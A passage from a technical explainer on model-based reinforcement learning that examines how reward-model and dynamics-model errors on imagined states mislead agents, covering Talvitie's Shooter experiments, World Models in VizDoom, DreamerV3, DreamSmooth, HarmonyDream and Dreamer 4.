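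Theorem 5 also uses an average error, whereas the bounds in the last section used the largest error anywhere. The average covers states that the agent's current plan or a good policy would visit. The agent's return falls short of the good policy's by at most 4/(1 − γ) times this average, plus a term for the planner's own limits. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 40, so the guarantee is loose, but a large error in a state that neither the plan nor the good policy reaches doesn't affect it.

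### Training the reward model on imagined states

If hallucinated reward error is what matters, designers can train the reward model to reduce it directly. Talvitie does this by extending an earlier algorithm, Hallucinated DAgger-MC (DAgger stands for "Data Aggregator"). Each iteration has four steps.

1. Choose starting states, half of them from play under the current plan and most of the rest from an exploration distribution, which is meant to include important states that the plan would miss.
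2. From each starting state, run the real game and the dynamics model in parallel with the same random actions.
3. At every step, store the imagined state and the action together with the reward that the real game paid. Ordinary training would store the real state instead.
4. Retrain the dynamics model, then retrain the reward model on the examples from step 3, giving later steps less weight, and make a new plan.

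In Shooter, step 3 pairs the misshapen explosion with the 20 points scored in the real game at the same moment. After enough examples, the reward model predicts 20 for that image. The dynamics model similarly learns from examples that pair the current imagined state with the next real state, which makes long rollouts more stable.

The original algorithm guaranteed a good policy only if an accurate dynamics model was available. The extended version needs only a reward model that predicts well from the imagined states and an exploration distribution that visits states and actions about as often as a good policy does. If the good policy visits some state and action ten times as often as the exploration distribution does, that part of the bound becomes ten times larger.

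The method trains the dynamics model to predict states, then fits the reward model to the remaining mistakes. This may not find the best pair of models, because a less accurate dynamics model might have allowed better reward predictions. Talvitie notes that the dynamics that give the best reward predictions might even be unrelated to the environment. Training both models only to predict reward is harder when rewards are rare, because most steps then provide little to learn from.

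The labels also become less informative as the two rollouts drift apart. If an imagined screen is no longer related to the real one, the reward model can at best predict the average reward that accompanied such screens. Because the reward model has learned to compensate for one dynamics model's mistakes, replacing that dynamics model requires retraining the reward model.

### How a perfect reward function failed

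Talvitie compared three reward models. One was "perfect" in that it followed the game's rules. It checked each target for an intact explosion, gave the appropriate points and subtracted 1 for a shot. The other two were learned, one from real states and one from imagined states. Talvitie paired each reward model with two dynamics models, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on its own imagined states. The planner used 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each action, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

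In the easiest version of the game, the dynamics model predicted each pixel from a seven-by-seven block of pixels, which is enough to predict every pixel correctly. With ordinary training, the agent did about as well as one that planned with a perfect dynamics model. Training the dynamics model on imagined states made it slightly less accurate, and the perfect reward model did worse than the learned ones as a result. The perfect reward model responded only to exact arrangements of pixels, whereas the learned models also gave sensible predictions for slightly wrong images. For the model trained only on real states, this was luck, because its training included no such images.

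In another version, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the dynamics model couldn't predict its position. With ordinary training, this small error spread through the rollouts and made them useless. Training the dynamics model on imagined states helped a lot, and training the reward model on them gave the best results with either dynamics model.

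The original game with the seven-by-five-pixel block gave the clearest result. Even with the more stable dynamics model, planning failed with the perfect reward function and did poorly with the reward model trained on real states. With the reward model trained on imagined states, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect dynamics model.

The dynamics model couldn't produce a proper explosion, so the perfect reward function gave no points for imagined hits. It still subtracted 1 for every shot, so firing seemed only to reduce the total reward. Correcting the reward function could not have helped, since it was already correct in every real state.

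Talvitie helped the agent considerably by following the optimal policy to produce the exploration distribution, so the training data were sure to include successful hits. An agent that began without such a policy and predicted that every shot would lose a point might rarely collect the examples it needed. The method also requires resetting the environment to chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a robot.

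The theory is also limited to deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose instead that the reward is either 0 or 20, with equal probability. If a perfect model runs in parallel with the real game, its reward is drawn independently, so the two rewards differ half the time. The measured error then averages 10, even though the model is correct.

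The theory also assumes that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the state. Random actions and fixed action sequences meet this condition, but a policy network may choose different actions in the real and imagined states, after which the two rollouts are no longer comparable. Talvitie argues that the assumptions are less restrictive than they seem, since random rollouts are common in planning and many environments that look random, such as Atari games, are deterministic but complicated.

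### Learning to survive in an imagined game

Shooter's planner undervalued good actions. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports the opposite error. Its agent was trained entirely inside a learned copy of a game, which predicted that the agent would survive far longer than it did in the real game.

The game was a scenario called Take Cover in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can step left, step right or stay still. The game gives no explicit reward, so Ha and Schmidhuber scored the agent by the number of time steps it stayed alive. A round lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and the task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 rounds.

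The training data came from 10,000 rounds of random play. One network compressed each image into a latent state of 64 numbers. A second network predicted the next latent state and the probability that the agent dies. If this probability exceeded 50%, the imagined round ended. Every imagined step without a predicted death added 1 to the score, so the system used the death prediction in place of a separate reward predictor like the one in Dreamer.

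Ha and Schmidhuber used the 50% cutoff because death is unlikely at any single step, and they found it more stable than drawing death at random. But the cutoff can hide danger that builds up over many steps. If the network predicted a 30% risk of death at each of ten steps, the simulated agent would always survive them, even though those odds imply only about a 3% chance of survival.

The controller, which chose the actions, had only 1,088 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it by an evolutionary method, which tries many versions of the controller and makes new ones that resemble the highest scorers. In their first attempts, the agent learned two tricks that do not work in the real game. It moved in ways that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rounds, and it made fireballs disappear as they began to form.

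Two features of the setup made such tricks easy to find. The controller's input included the internal state of the prediction network, so in the imagined game it could in effect read the game's memory. The recordings also contained few examples of an agent surviving much longer than 210 steps, the approximate average for random play. A controller that scored well soon reached states for which the network had little training data.

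The rule of one point per step alive was correct, and "no death" is a reasonable prediction for a state with no fireball. The main fault was that the model left out a fireball that should have been there, which makes this a case of model exploitation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, similarly distinguishes gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of a training environment. Ha and Schmidhuber didn't measure the errors in predicted death separately, so the experiment can't show how much those errors contributed to the problem.

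### Why more randomness helped

The prediction network gives a probability distribution over next states, and the imagined game draws one at random. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The table gives average survival in steps, with the spread after the ±.

| Temperature τ | Imagined score | Real score |
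|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier result on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost the full 2,100 steps in the imagined game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived longer in the real game than in the imagined one and beat the best earlier result.

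At the low temperature of τ = 0.1, the agent did not learn to dodge because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever it did. The network represents the next state as a mixture of possibilities, such as a monster throwing a fireball or holding still. Programs commonly apply temperature by raising each possibility's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A fireball with a 10% chance at τ = 1 then has about a 13% chance at τ = 1.15, 1% at τ = 0.5, and one in several billion at τ = 0.1.

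At higher temperatures, fireballs appear and follow less predictable paths. A trick that depends on the network responding to certain movements the same way every time often fails. The agent scores better by learning to avoid fireballs in general, and this skill carries over to the real game. *World Models* and its conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), report that agents that do well at higher temperatures generally do better in the normal setting.

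Too much randomness makes the imagined game so hard that the agent learns less. At τ = 1.30 its score in the real game fell to 753, although it played more safely and its results varied less.

Randomness doesn't correct the model's errors, and the imagined scores are no help in choosing the temperature. The two agents with the highest imagined scores had the two lowest real scores. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test agents in the real game to learn that a temperature of 1.15 worked best.

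For harder tasks, *World Models* proposes running each new agent in the real game and retraining the model on the recordings. This addresses the cause, because the recordings cover the states that the agent has learned to reach. Talvitie's method also collects new data in each iteration, but its guarantee wouldn't apply to the VizDoom controller, whose actions depend on the state.

### Similar total error, very different success

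More recently, *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, September 2026) also tested a perfect reward function on wrong states, giving every agent the true reward and varying only the errors in predicted states.

The world is an eight-by-eight grid, divided by a wall with one door. The agent must pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six affect the outcome: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object.

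The planner compares every sequence of up to four moves. It applies the true reward to the predicted states and scores the last state of each sequence from an exact table of values. It uses no learned reward model or value function that could be wrong.

Wang, Fan and Huang added random noise to the true dynamics, either mostly to the relevant numbers or only to the irrelevant ones. One model had a total error of 0.151, all of it in the irrelevant numbers except for the unavoidable part, and its agent reached the goal 97% of the time. Another model had a total error of 0.152, but much of it was in the relevant numbers, and its agent reached the goal 37% of the time.

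The proposed measure, decision-relevant prediction error, is the average squared error over ten predicted steps, with each number weighted by how much a change in it would alter the best achievable return. Distractions get a weight of zero. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for this measure and −0.25 for total error, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. Weighting all relevant numbers equally worked just as well.

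The reward function determines which numbers are relevant. In the original task, a colour marker was only a distraction. In a variant, it determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard with a reward of −1. An agent whose model had noise in that marker succeeded 97% of the time in the original task but 82% of the time in the variant, where most of its failures ended in the hazard. A designer who keeps a dynamics model but changes the reward can therefore make a previously harmless error cause failures.

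The results are weaker for models that learned their dynamics from data. One of them was trained only on random moves, which rarely led to the key. When the agent picked up the key in imagination, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Plans that should have led through the door therefore never got through it in imagination, and the true reward function gave them no reward. The agent never succeeded, although its model's average errors were small. As in Shooter, a correct reward function missed a reward because the predicted state lacked the feature that earns it.

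The new measure would also have missed this failure, because it too is an average and the pickup is a single rare event. Among seven other learned models, the one with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Estimating the weights from data also failed, with about 40% of the weight placed on distractions. The measure therefore works mainly when a designer already knows which parts of the state matter and the errors resemble random noise.

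### How state errors become reward errors

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (June 2026) derives a bound on how fast errors in predicted states can affect predicted rewards. A graph world model represents the environment as a network of nodes and links, such as software tools and the connections between them. The paper also gives a simpler bound for ordinary latent states.

Let ε_F and ε_R be the largest one-step errors of the dynamics model and the reward model, and let L_F and L_R be their Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a change in the state can change each prediction. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error in predicted reward after k steps is at most

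L_R · ε_F · (1 + L_F + L_F² + … + L_F^(k−1)) + ε_R

With L_F = 1 and no discounting, adding up H steps gives a return error of at most

L_R · ε_F · H(H − 1)/2 + ε_R · H

For example, suppose L_F and L_R are both 1 and both one-step errors are 0.1. Over 10 steps, state errors can contribute 4.5 and the reward model's own errors 1. Over 50 steps, they can contribute 122.5 and 5. If L_F is 1.2, the state error after 20 steps can be about 187 times the one-step error, compared with 20 times when L_F is 1.

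The formula also helps explain how Shooter's perfect reward function could fail. Its error was zero in every real state, but a few wrong pixels could change the reward from 20 to 0, so L_R was very large. Training on imagined states reduces this sensitivity in those states, because the reward model learns to give the misshapen explosion the same 20 points as an intact one.

When a model predicts both nodes and links, errors in each can cause errors in the other. A wrong node leads to a wrong link, which then carries wrong information to other nodes. Suppose node errors and link errors would each stay constant alone, but at every step each adds a tenth of its size to the other. Together they can grow by 10% a step, or about 21-fold over 32 steps. In simulations with changing links, models trained on such changes had about one-eleventh as much error after 32 steps as models trained with fixed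 links.

This growth is a worst case, and it mostly didn't occur in the simulations with fixed links. For five of the six types of model, the median error was lower after 32 steps than after one, because the simulated system tended to damp errors. The return lost through bad plans was still much larger at 32 steps than at one step on every type of network. A longer horizon can raise that loss even when errors stay small, because more steps count toward the return.

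## Dreamer: a policy trained on predicted rewards

The VizDoom agent earned one point for each step it stayed alive, so a predictor of death was enough to score an imagined round. Most tasks have no such simple rule, so Dreamer, a series of agents developed mainly at Google DeepMind, learns a separate reward model and trains its policy on the predicted rewards. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version, DreamerV3. With a single configuration, it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and the search for diamonds in Minecraft.

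### From an image to an imagined reward

Four processes run side by side.

1. The policy acts in the environment without planning, and the agent stores the images, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, a memory of past play.
2. The agent trains its world model and its reward model on stored sequences.
3. Starting from stored situations, it generates imagined rollouts with a horizon of 16 steps.
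4. It computes returns from the predicted rewards and uses them to update the value function and the policy.

The latent state consists of a running memory and a set of discrete codes that describe the current moment. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous latent state and action. In real play, an encoder computes the codes from the image and the memory. In an imagined rollout there is no image, so the dynamics model predicts the codes from the memory alone. Training penalizes the KL divergence between the encoded and the predicted codes. The penalty has no effect when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without this limit, the agent could make the codes easy to predict by removing all information from them.

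Three more networks take the latent state as input. A decoder reconstructs the image, which forces the latent state to keep information about it. The reward model predicts the reward. A continuation predictor estimates whether the episode continues, and wrongly predicting that it ends has the same effect as missing every later reward.

The reward model trains on codes from real images but then scores codes that the dynamics model predicts. An agent trained this way did poorly in Shooter, where the imagined images were unlike any real one. DreamerV3 relies on the KL penalty to keep the two sets of codes similar.

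### From predicted rewards to a policy

Each imagined state gets a target called the λ-return (lambda-return), which the agent computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

R = r̂ + γ ĉ [(1 − λ) v′ + λ R′]

Here r̂ is the predicted reward for the step, ĉ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, v′ is the value function's estimate for the next imagined state, and R′ is that state's λ-return. At the last state, R is the value function's estimate.

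The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the target depends on predicted rewards further ahead. At λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus a value estimate. At λ = 1, it is the sum of all predicted rewards up to the horizon plus the final value, which is the decision rule from the first section. With λ = 0.95 and DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 predicted ten steps ahead adds about 0.58 to the target directly, and the rest of its discounted value has to come from the value estimates for the steps in between.

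The value function matters a great deal here because the agent discounts future rewards slowly. If every step gave the same reward, the first 16 steps would account for under 5% of the return. The value function, which Hafner and colleagues call the critic, learns to predict the distribution of λ-returns from each state, and the agent uses the mean of that distribution.

The policy, or actor, learns by comparing an imagined action's λ-return with the value function's estimate, a comparison similar to Dyna's. A small bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring.

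The agent also divides returns by their typical range when that range exceeds 1, so that the same randomness bonus suits tasks with large and small rewards. Suppose a task has given no reward so far and predicted returns differ by 0.0001 because of errors in the networks. Dividing by the range would give these errors as much influence as real rewards. Without this division, they are smaller than the bonus's weight of 0.0003, so the agent can keep exploring.

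### Whether real rewards reach the value function

In the Nature article, Dreamer's value function trains on recorded sequences, with the real rewards, as well as on imagined rollouts. The recorded sequences have a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added them to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023), a study of Dreamer's reward predictions, instead states that the value function gets its training signal only through the reward model. The current text of the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), also includes the training on recorded sequences, so Lee and colleagues probably worked from an earlier version.

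Training the value function on real rewards only partly corrects for a reward that the reward model misses. For a state just before a reward of 1 that the model misses entirely, the value target is 1 in recorded play and 0 in imagination. If both kinds of example are equally common, the value function settles at 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The correction helps the policy even less, because when an imagined rollout continues past the missed reward, the λ-return at λ = 0.95 gives each value estimate along the way only 5% of the weight, and the rest depends on predictions that leave the reward out.

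### How Dreamer encodes a reward

Rewards differ in scale between tasks, and often within a single task. In a version of the robot task RoboDesk that Lee and colleagues used, each step earns between 0 and 10 for moving objects closer to their targets, and finishing a subtask earns 300. Under plain squared error, predicting 0 when the reward is 300 gives a loss of 90,000, while being off by 1 on an ordinary step gives a loss of 1. Losses of such different sizes can make training unstable.

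DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 300 into 5.7, 10 into 2.4 and −10 into −2.4, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. Its inverse, symexp, turns predictions back into rewards.

The reward model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible rewards, called bins, which are close together near zero and increasingly far apart beyond it. The predicted reward is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. For training, the agent splits each real reward between the two nearest bins, a scheme called two-hot encoding. If these bins are at 1 and 3, a reward of 1.5 becomes a probability of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The loss compares only probabilities, so a reward of 300 doesn't produce a larger update than a reward of 3. One passage of the Nature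 article says that the reward model trains on squared error after symlog, but its Methods section specifies the two-hot loss.

The outermost bins lie at symexp(20) and symexp(−20), or about plus and minus 485 million. If the random initial weights put 0.000001 more probability on the top bin than on the bottom one, the predicted reward is about 485. Hafner and colleagues noticed that such large early predictions delayed learning, so they set the initial output weights of the reward model and the value function to zero. This makes all bins equally likely at first, so the positive and negative bins cancel and every prediction is zero.

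An untrained DreamerV3 agent thus predicts zero reward everywhere, as Sutton's Dyna-Q did for untried actions. The reward model has to learn each reward from examples, and if a reward is rare, the prediction may never rise far above zero.

### Why a late prediction can cost more than none

Lee and colleagues found that DreamerV3's reward model failed to predict many sparse rewards, which occur at only a few steps. When a robot pushes a block into a bin, for example, the reward comes at the step when the block first touches the bin. The images just before and after look almost the same, so even a person would struggle to identify the exact step.

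The explanation starts from squared error. Suppose a reward of 1 occurs at step 4 and the model predicts it at step 5. The model is then wrong by 1 at both steps, for a total squared error of 2. If it predicts no reward, it is wrong only at step 4, and the total is 1. If the designers spread the reward evenly over steps 3, 4 and 5, predicting that same spread one step late gives a total of 2/9, which is less than the 1/3 for predicting no reward.

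| Prediction | Cost with the whole reward at one step | Cost with the reward spread over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step late | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22 |
| Nothing | 1 | 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33 |

When the reward is spread out, the late prediction still overlaps the true reward at two steps, so its error is lower than if the model had predicted no reward. If the reward covers nine steps, this holds for predictions up to four steps late.

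The explanation is incomplete, because the model can also spread its prediction over several steps. If a reward of 1 falls on one of two steps that look alike, predicting 0.5 for both gives a total squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for predicting zero, and the predictions still add up to the full reward. Over n equally likely steps, the error is 1 − 1/n. Squared error therefore favours small predictions over none, but only slightly when the timing is very uncertain. With ten steps, spreading the prediction reduces the error by just a tenth, so training pushes a network that starts at zero weakly towards it. Limited training may then explain much of the failure to predict reward.

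DreamerV3 uses the two-hot loss instead of squared error, but the comparison is similar. Confidently predicting the reward too late is badly wrong at two steps, while confidently predicting zero is badly wrong at only one. Lee and colleagues also tried squared error and absolute error on RoboDesk, but rewards remained hard to predict. Absolute error made the agent clearly worse. The prediction that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is zero whenever a step is more likely than not to earn no reward.

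### DreamSmooth: spreading rewards over time

The remedy in *DreamSmooth* takes one extra line of code. After each episode, the agent smooths the recorded rewards before storing them, so it never learns from the originals. Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of smoothing. Gaussian smoothing spreads each reward in a bell shape over earlier and later steps. Uniform smoothing spreads it equally over nine steps centred on the original step. An exponential moving average spreads it over later steps only.

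None of these smoothing methods should change which policy is best. Delaying rewards by a moving average is a form of the potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell described. Gaussian and uniform smoothing keep each episode's return the same if the formula corrects for discounting. Lee and colleagues' code listing omits this correction, but at γ = 0.997 moving a reward by three steps changes its discounted value by less than 1%. A more serious problem is that a smoothed reward can arrive before the event that earns it. The reward model then has to predict what the agent will do next, and the correct prediction changes as the policy changes.

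The experiments used four tasks with sparse rewards. In RoboDesk, a robot arm has to put one block in a bin, push another off a table and press a button, in that order. In the Hand task, a simulated robotic hand turns a block to a series of orientations, each worth 300 points. In Earthmoving, a wheel loader picks up rocks and dumps them in a truck. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements that each earn a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks them. Each task had three training runs with different random seeds.

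Without reward smoothing, DreamerV3 learned the first RoboDesk subtask but did not progress further, because its reward model didn't reliably predict the reward for completing the second. In Earthmoving, it often dropped the rocks beside the truck. Gaussian and uniform smoothing clearly improved final performance and learning speed on RoboDesk, Hand and Earthmoving. Moving-average smoothing helped less. Rewards are easier to predict in the seven tasks tested from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, and in the six Atari games, and smoothing made little difference there.

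Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to better reward prediction, since they changed nothing else. But smoothing also changes the rewards the policy is trained on. An imagined rollout that stops just before the block reaches the bin gets no reward without smoothing but some with Gaussian smoothing, so part of the gain may come from these earlier rewards.

Two further experiments on DreamerV3 tested other explanations for the missed rewards.

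- **Too few examples.** On RoboDesk, the agent drew half of its training sequences from those that contained a sparse reward. It did better than ordinary DreamerV3 but learned more slowly than with smoothing. Designers also have to know in advance which rewards to favour.
- **Too small a network.** Enlarging the reward model from 4 layers of 768 units to 6 layers of 1,280 units had almost no effect.

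So the shortage of examples explains part of the problem, and the size of the reward model very little.

Smoothing also helped two other agents on the Hand task. TD-MPC, a planner, couldn't consistently reach even the first orientation without smoothing, but learned to do so with it, from either camera images or direct measurements. MBPO, which trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, also learned the first orientation with smoothing, but only after Lee and colleagues filled its replay buffer with 100 episodes from a trained DreamerV3 agent. Without smoothing, it failed even with those episodes. Both agents failed on the other sparse-reward tasks. EfficientZero, a relative of MuZero, handles uncertain reward timing differently, by predicting the total reward over a stretch of steps.

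### Better prediction and lower scores in Crafter

In Crafter, the smoothed reward model detected rewards more often for 15 of the 19 achievements the agents reached. But the agent scored worse with Gaussian or uniform smoothing than ordinary DreamerV3 did.

The way prediction was measured explains some of this. Lee and colleagues counted a reward as predicted if the model's output exceeded half of the reward it had trained on. For a single reward of 1, ordinary DreamerV3 must therefore output more than 0.5. Gaussian smoothing at their usual setting lowers the peak of that reward to about 0.13, so an output of 0.07 is enough. The measure also does not count predictions of rewards that never come.

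Lee and colleagues suspect that those false high rewards are the cause. Crafter has many sources of reward, and a model that has to predict rewards in advance may predict them too often. They tested this with two one-sided versions of uniform smoothing. One based each smoothed reward on the current step and the four before it, and the other on the current step and the four after it. The backward-looking version performed best, followed by the symmetrical one and then the forward-looking one. The plots of predicted rewards are consistent with this order, since symmetrical and forward-looking smoothing, which both require predicting rewards in advance, produced more false high rewards than backward-looking smoothing or no smoothing.

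Smoothing replaced one kind of reward error with another. This helped in RoboDesk, where missing a reward of 300 stopped all further progress, but not in Crafter, where new rewards are worth 1 each and come from many sources. A designer who measures only how many of the actual rewards the model predicts would choose the wrong smoothing for Crafter.

### One reward beside thousands of pixels

Smoothing changes the labels that the reward model learns from. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead examines the latent state that the model takes as input. In Dreamer, the losses for reconstructing images and predicting rewards both shape this state. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contributes 12,288 numbers to the loss, and the reward contributes one. Ma and colleagues found that the reward loss in DreamerV2, the previous version, was about a hundredth of the image loss.

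The latent state can then describe the scene well but leave out the detail that determines the reward. Ma and colleagues tested this on a task in which a robot arm has to pull up a lever. They trained two agents on the same 250,000 recorded steps, one with the standard loss weights and one with the reward loss multiplied by 100. They then gave both agents a sequence in which the arm moved but failed to lift the lever. The standard agent had learned that the lever moves when the arm does, and it predicted the wrong transitions and rewards. The agent trained with the larger reward weight predicted both correctly.

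This failure begins in the world model, and giving the reward loss more influence over the latent state addresses it there.

The right weight differs between tasks, and HarmonyDream learns it during training. In its basic form, the method divides each loss L by a learned number σ and adds log σ. The total is smallest when σ equals the average loss, so each scaled loss averages 1. A tiny reward loss would then get a huge weight, which can make training unstable, so Ma and colleagues replaced log σ with log(1 + σ). With this change, a reward loss that averages 0.01 gets a weight of about 9.5 instead of 100.

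The robot experiments used five random seeds per task. On the two hardest of six Meta-world robot-arm tasks, the agent succeeded more than 75% of the time on one and more than 90% on the other, while DreamerV2 learned nothing useful. On two tasks from RLBench, another robot-arm benchmark, success rose by 28 and 50 percentage points. Combined with DreamerV3, the method averaged 136.5% of human performance on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each. It also did much better than DreamerV3 alone at hunting cows in Minecraft.

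DreamerV3's two-hot loss makes the reward loss larger, but on RLBench Ma and colleagues still found it about a hundred times smaller than the image loss.

Other evidence suggests that rewards matter less in shaping the latent state. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value losses or the image loss from influencing DreamerV3's latent state, and found that performance depended mainly on the image loss. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) reports no significant difference between training a reconstruction of the later Dreamer 4 world model for 30,000 further steps with a reward loss and without one.

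The results are compatible. Ma and colleagues also found that an agent trained without the image loss did badly. Their largest gains came where a small object determines the reward or the background is distracting. They report only marginal gains in Crafter and the standard control tasks, which have clear images and prominent objects. So a missed reward in Crafter is probably due more to timing and rare examples than to a latent state that omits the relevant object.

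### Dreamer 4: rewards from recorded play

DreamerV3 keeps collecting new experience, so a policy that pursues a wrongly predicted high reward eventually produces experience that contradicts the prediction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents the next version, Dreamer 4, which lacks this safeguard. It learns to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players, without interacting with the game during training.

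The recordings include a log of events, such as mining iron ore or crafting a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward given only when the event occurs. Training has three phases. First, a network with 2 billion parameters learns to compress the video and to predict how it continues after each mouse and keyboard action. Next, the agent learns to imitate the players and to predict the rewards of the task it is given. Finally, it improves its policy on imagined rollouts, with the world model and reward model fixed.

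The reward model uses the same kind of bins as DreamerV3. At each step it predicts the current reward and the rewards for the next eight steps. Because task events are rare, half of the training sequences contain a completed task, as in Lee and colleagues' oversampling test. The dynamics model trains only on the other half, which represents ordinary play, because too many successes in its training data would make it predict success too often. The reward model trains on both halves, so it could have the same bias. When an event is more common in training than in play, a network will tend to overestimate its probability in ambiguous cases.

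Another precaution keeps the task out of the dynamics model. The parts of the network that predict rewards and choose actions can read the imagined scene, but the scene predictor can't read them. Telling the agent to look for diamonds therefore can't by itself make diamonds appear in the imagined video, because the task can affect the video only through the agent's actions.

The policy update also limits the damage from wrong rewards. It uses only the sign of the difference between the λ-return and the value estimate, so a greatly inflated reward changes the policy no more than a slightly inflated one. A second term penalizes the policy for departing from the behavior it learned by imitating the players, which keeps it closer to situations that the recordings cover. However, the value function trains only on predicted rewards, whereas DreamerV3 adds a term for real ones.

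Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. The table compares the policy before and after training in imagination.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After training in imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
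| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The gain is largest for the late items, which the agent had not learned to reach reliably from the players' recordings alone. The agent also made iron pickaxes sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17. It found diamonds in seven of 1,000 attempts. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a Google model that processes text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11.2% of episodes and never found a diamond.

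All ten training runs in DreamerV3's own Minecraft experiment found diamonds, but the conditions were in some respects easier than Dreamer 4's. DreamerV3's agent practised in the game for up to 100 million steps, crafted items with single commands and broke blocks faster than a human player can. Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard as people do.

During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of tasks, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The reward model therefore only had to recognize when each short task was complete, and never had to credit an action for a diamond mined 20 minutes later.

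Training on the predicted rewards led to higher success rates than imitation alone, but those rates reflect the errors of all the models together. Hafner and colleagues say that items in the imagined inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. If an imagined log turns into something else, the policy may learn from a wrong reward even though the reward model judged the imagined scene correctly.

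### Rewards that exist only in imagination

If the model predicts a high reward for imagined states that give none in the environment, the policy can learn to seek those states. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, claims that this happened to DreamerV3 in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. After 500,000 steps, averaged over five seeds, the imagined reward was 1.50, or 50 times the reward of 0.030 in the replay buffer. The agent's return in test runs stayed below 0.05. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05.

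One independent researcher wrote the preprint, and its result has no known independent confirmation. Its figures also raise doubts. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, when the two averages were 0.10 and 0.002, so it did not build up over training. The replay buffer contains behaviour from all stages of training, whereas the imagined rollouts follow the current policy, so measuring the reward model's error would require running the current policy in the real maze and comparing the rewards.

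Khassanov also reports that a fall in the KL divergence between encoded and predicted codes signals the failure about 50,000 steps ahead, with a correlation of −0.91. But one quantity rose steadily during training while the other fell, so they would correlate strongly even if they were unrelated. One proposed remedy increases the weight of the dynamics loss when the divergence drops below 0.5 nats. This would have no effect in standard DreamerV3, where the loss is constant whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. The claim that three remedies together reduce the gap about 14-fold is a model's prediction rather than an experimental result.

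The Crafter experiments are better evidence that false high rewards can harm a Dreamer agent, since Lee and colleagues varied the smoothing and saw both the predictions and the scores change. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a larger example from outside the Dreamer series, in which a policy learned a battle game with ten heroes entirely inside a world model, in imagined episodes of 1,400 time steps. The model gave out too much experience, the points that heroes collect as they play. In real games, the policy's kills, deaths and wins all fell because it was learning to stop fighting, but no measurement inside the imagined game revealed the problem.

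The developers first reduced the reward for experience and gave winning more weight, after which the policy won about a third of its real games on one of the two sides. They then repeatedly retrained the world model on the policy's latest real games, which raised the win rate by 9.2 percentage points (uncertainty range 3.5 to 14.7) with the training method otherwise unchanged. They also kept each new policy close to the best one so far, which they replaced only when a new policy won more real games. The final policy won 70% of its games. The excess experience may come from wrongly predicted events rather than wrong rewards for those events, so the case is closer to VizDoom than to a pure failure of a reward model.

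Such failures can be avoided. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents an agent that plans in a learned latent space, compares predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. The differences were small over three seeds with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the agent looking only a few steps ahead and planning again after every real step, which gives errors little time to build up. The battle-game policy did neither, and took 1,400 imagined steps between one real observation and the next.

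## MuZero and TD-MPC2: predicted rewards inside a search

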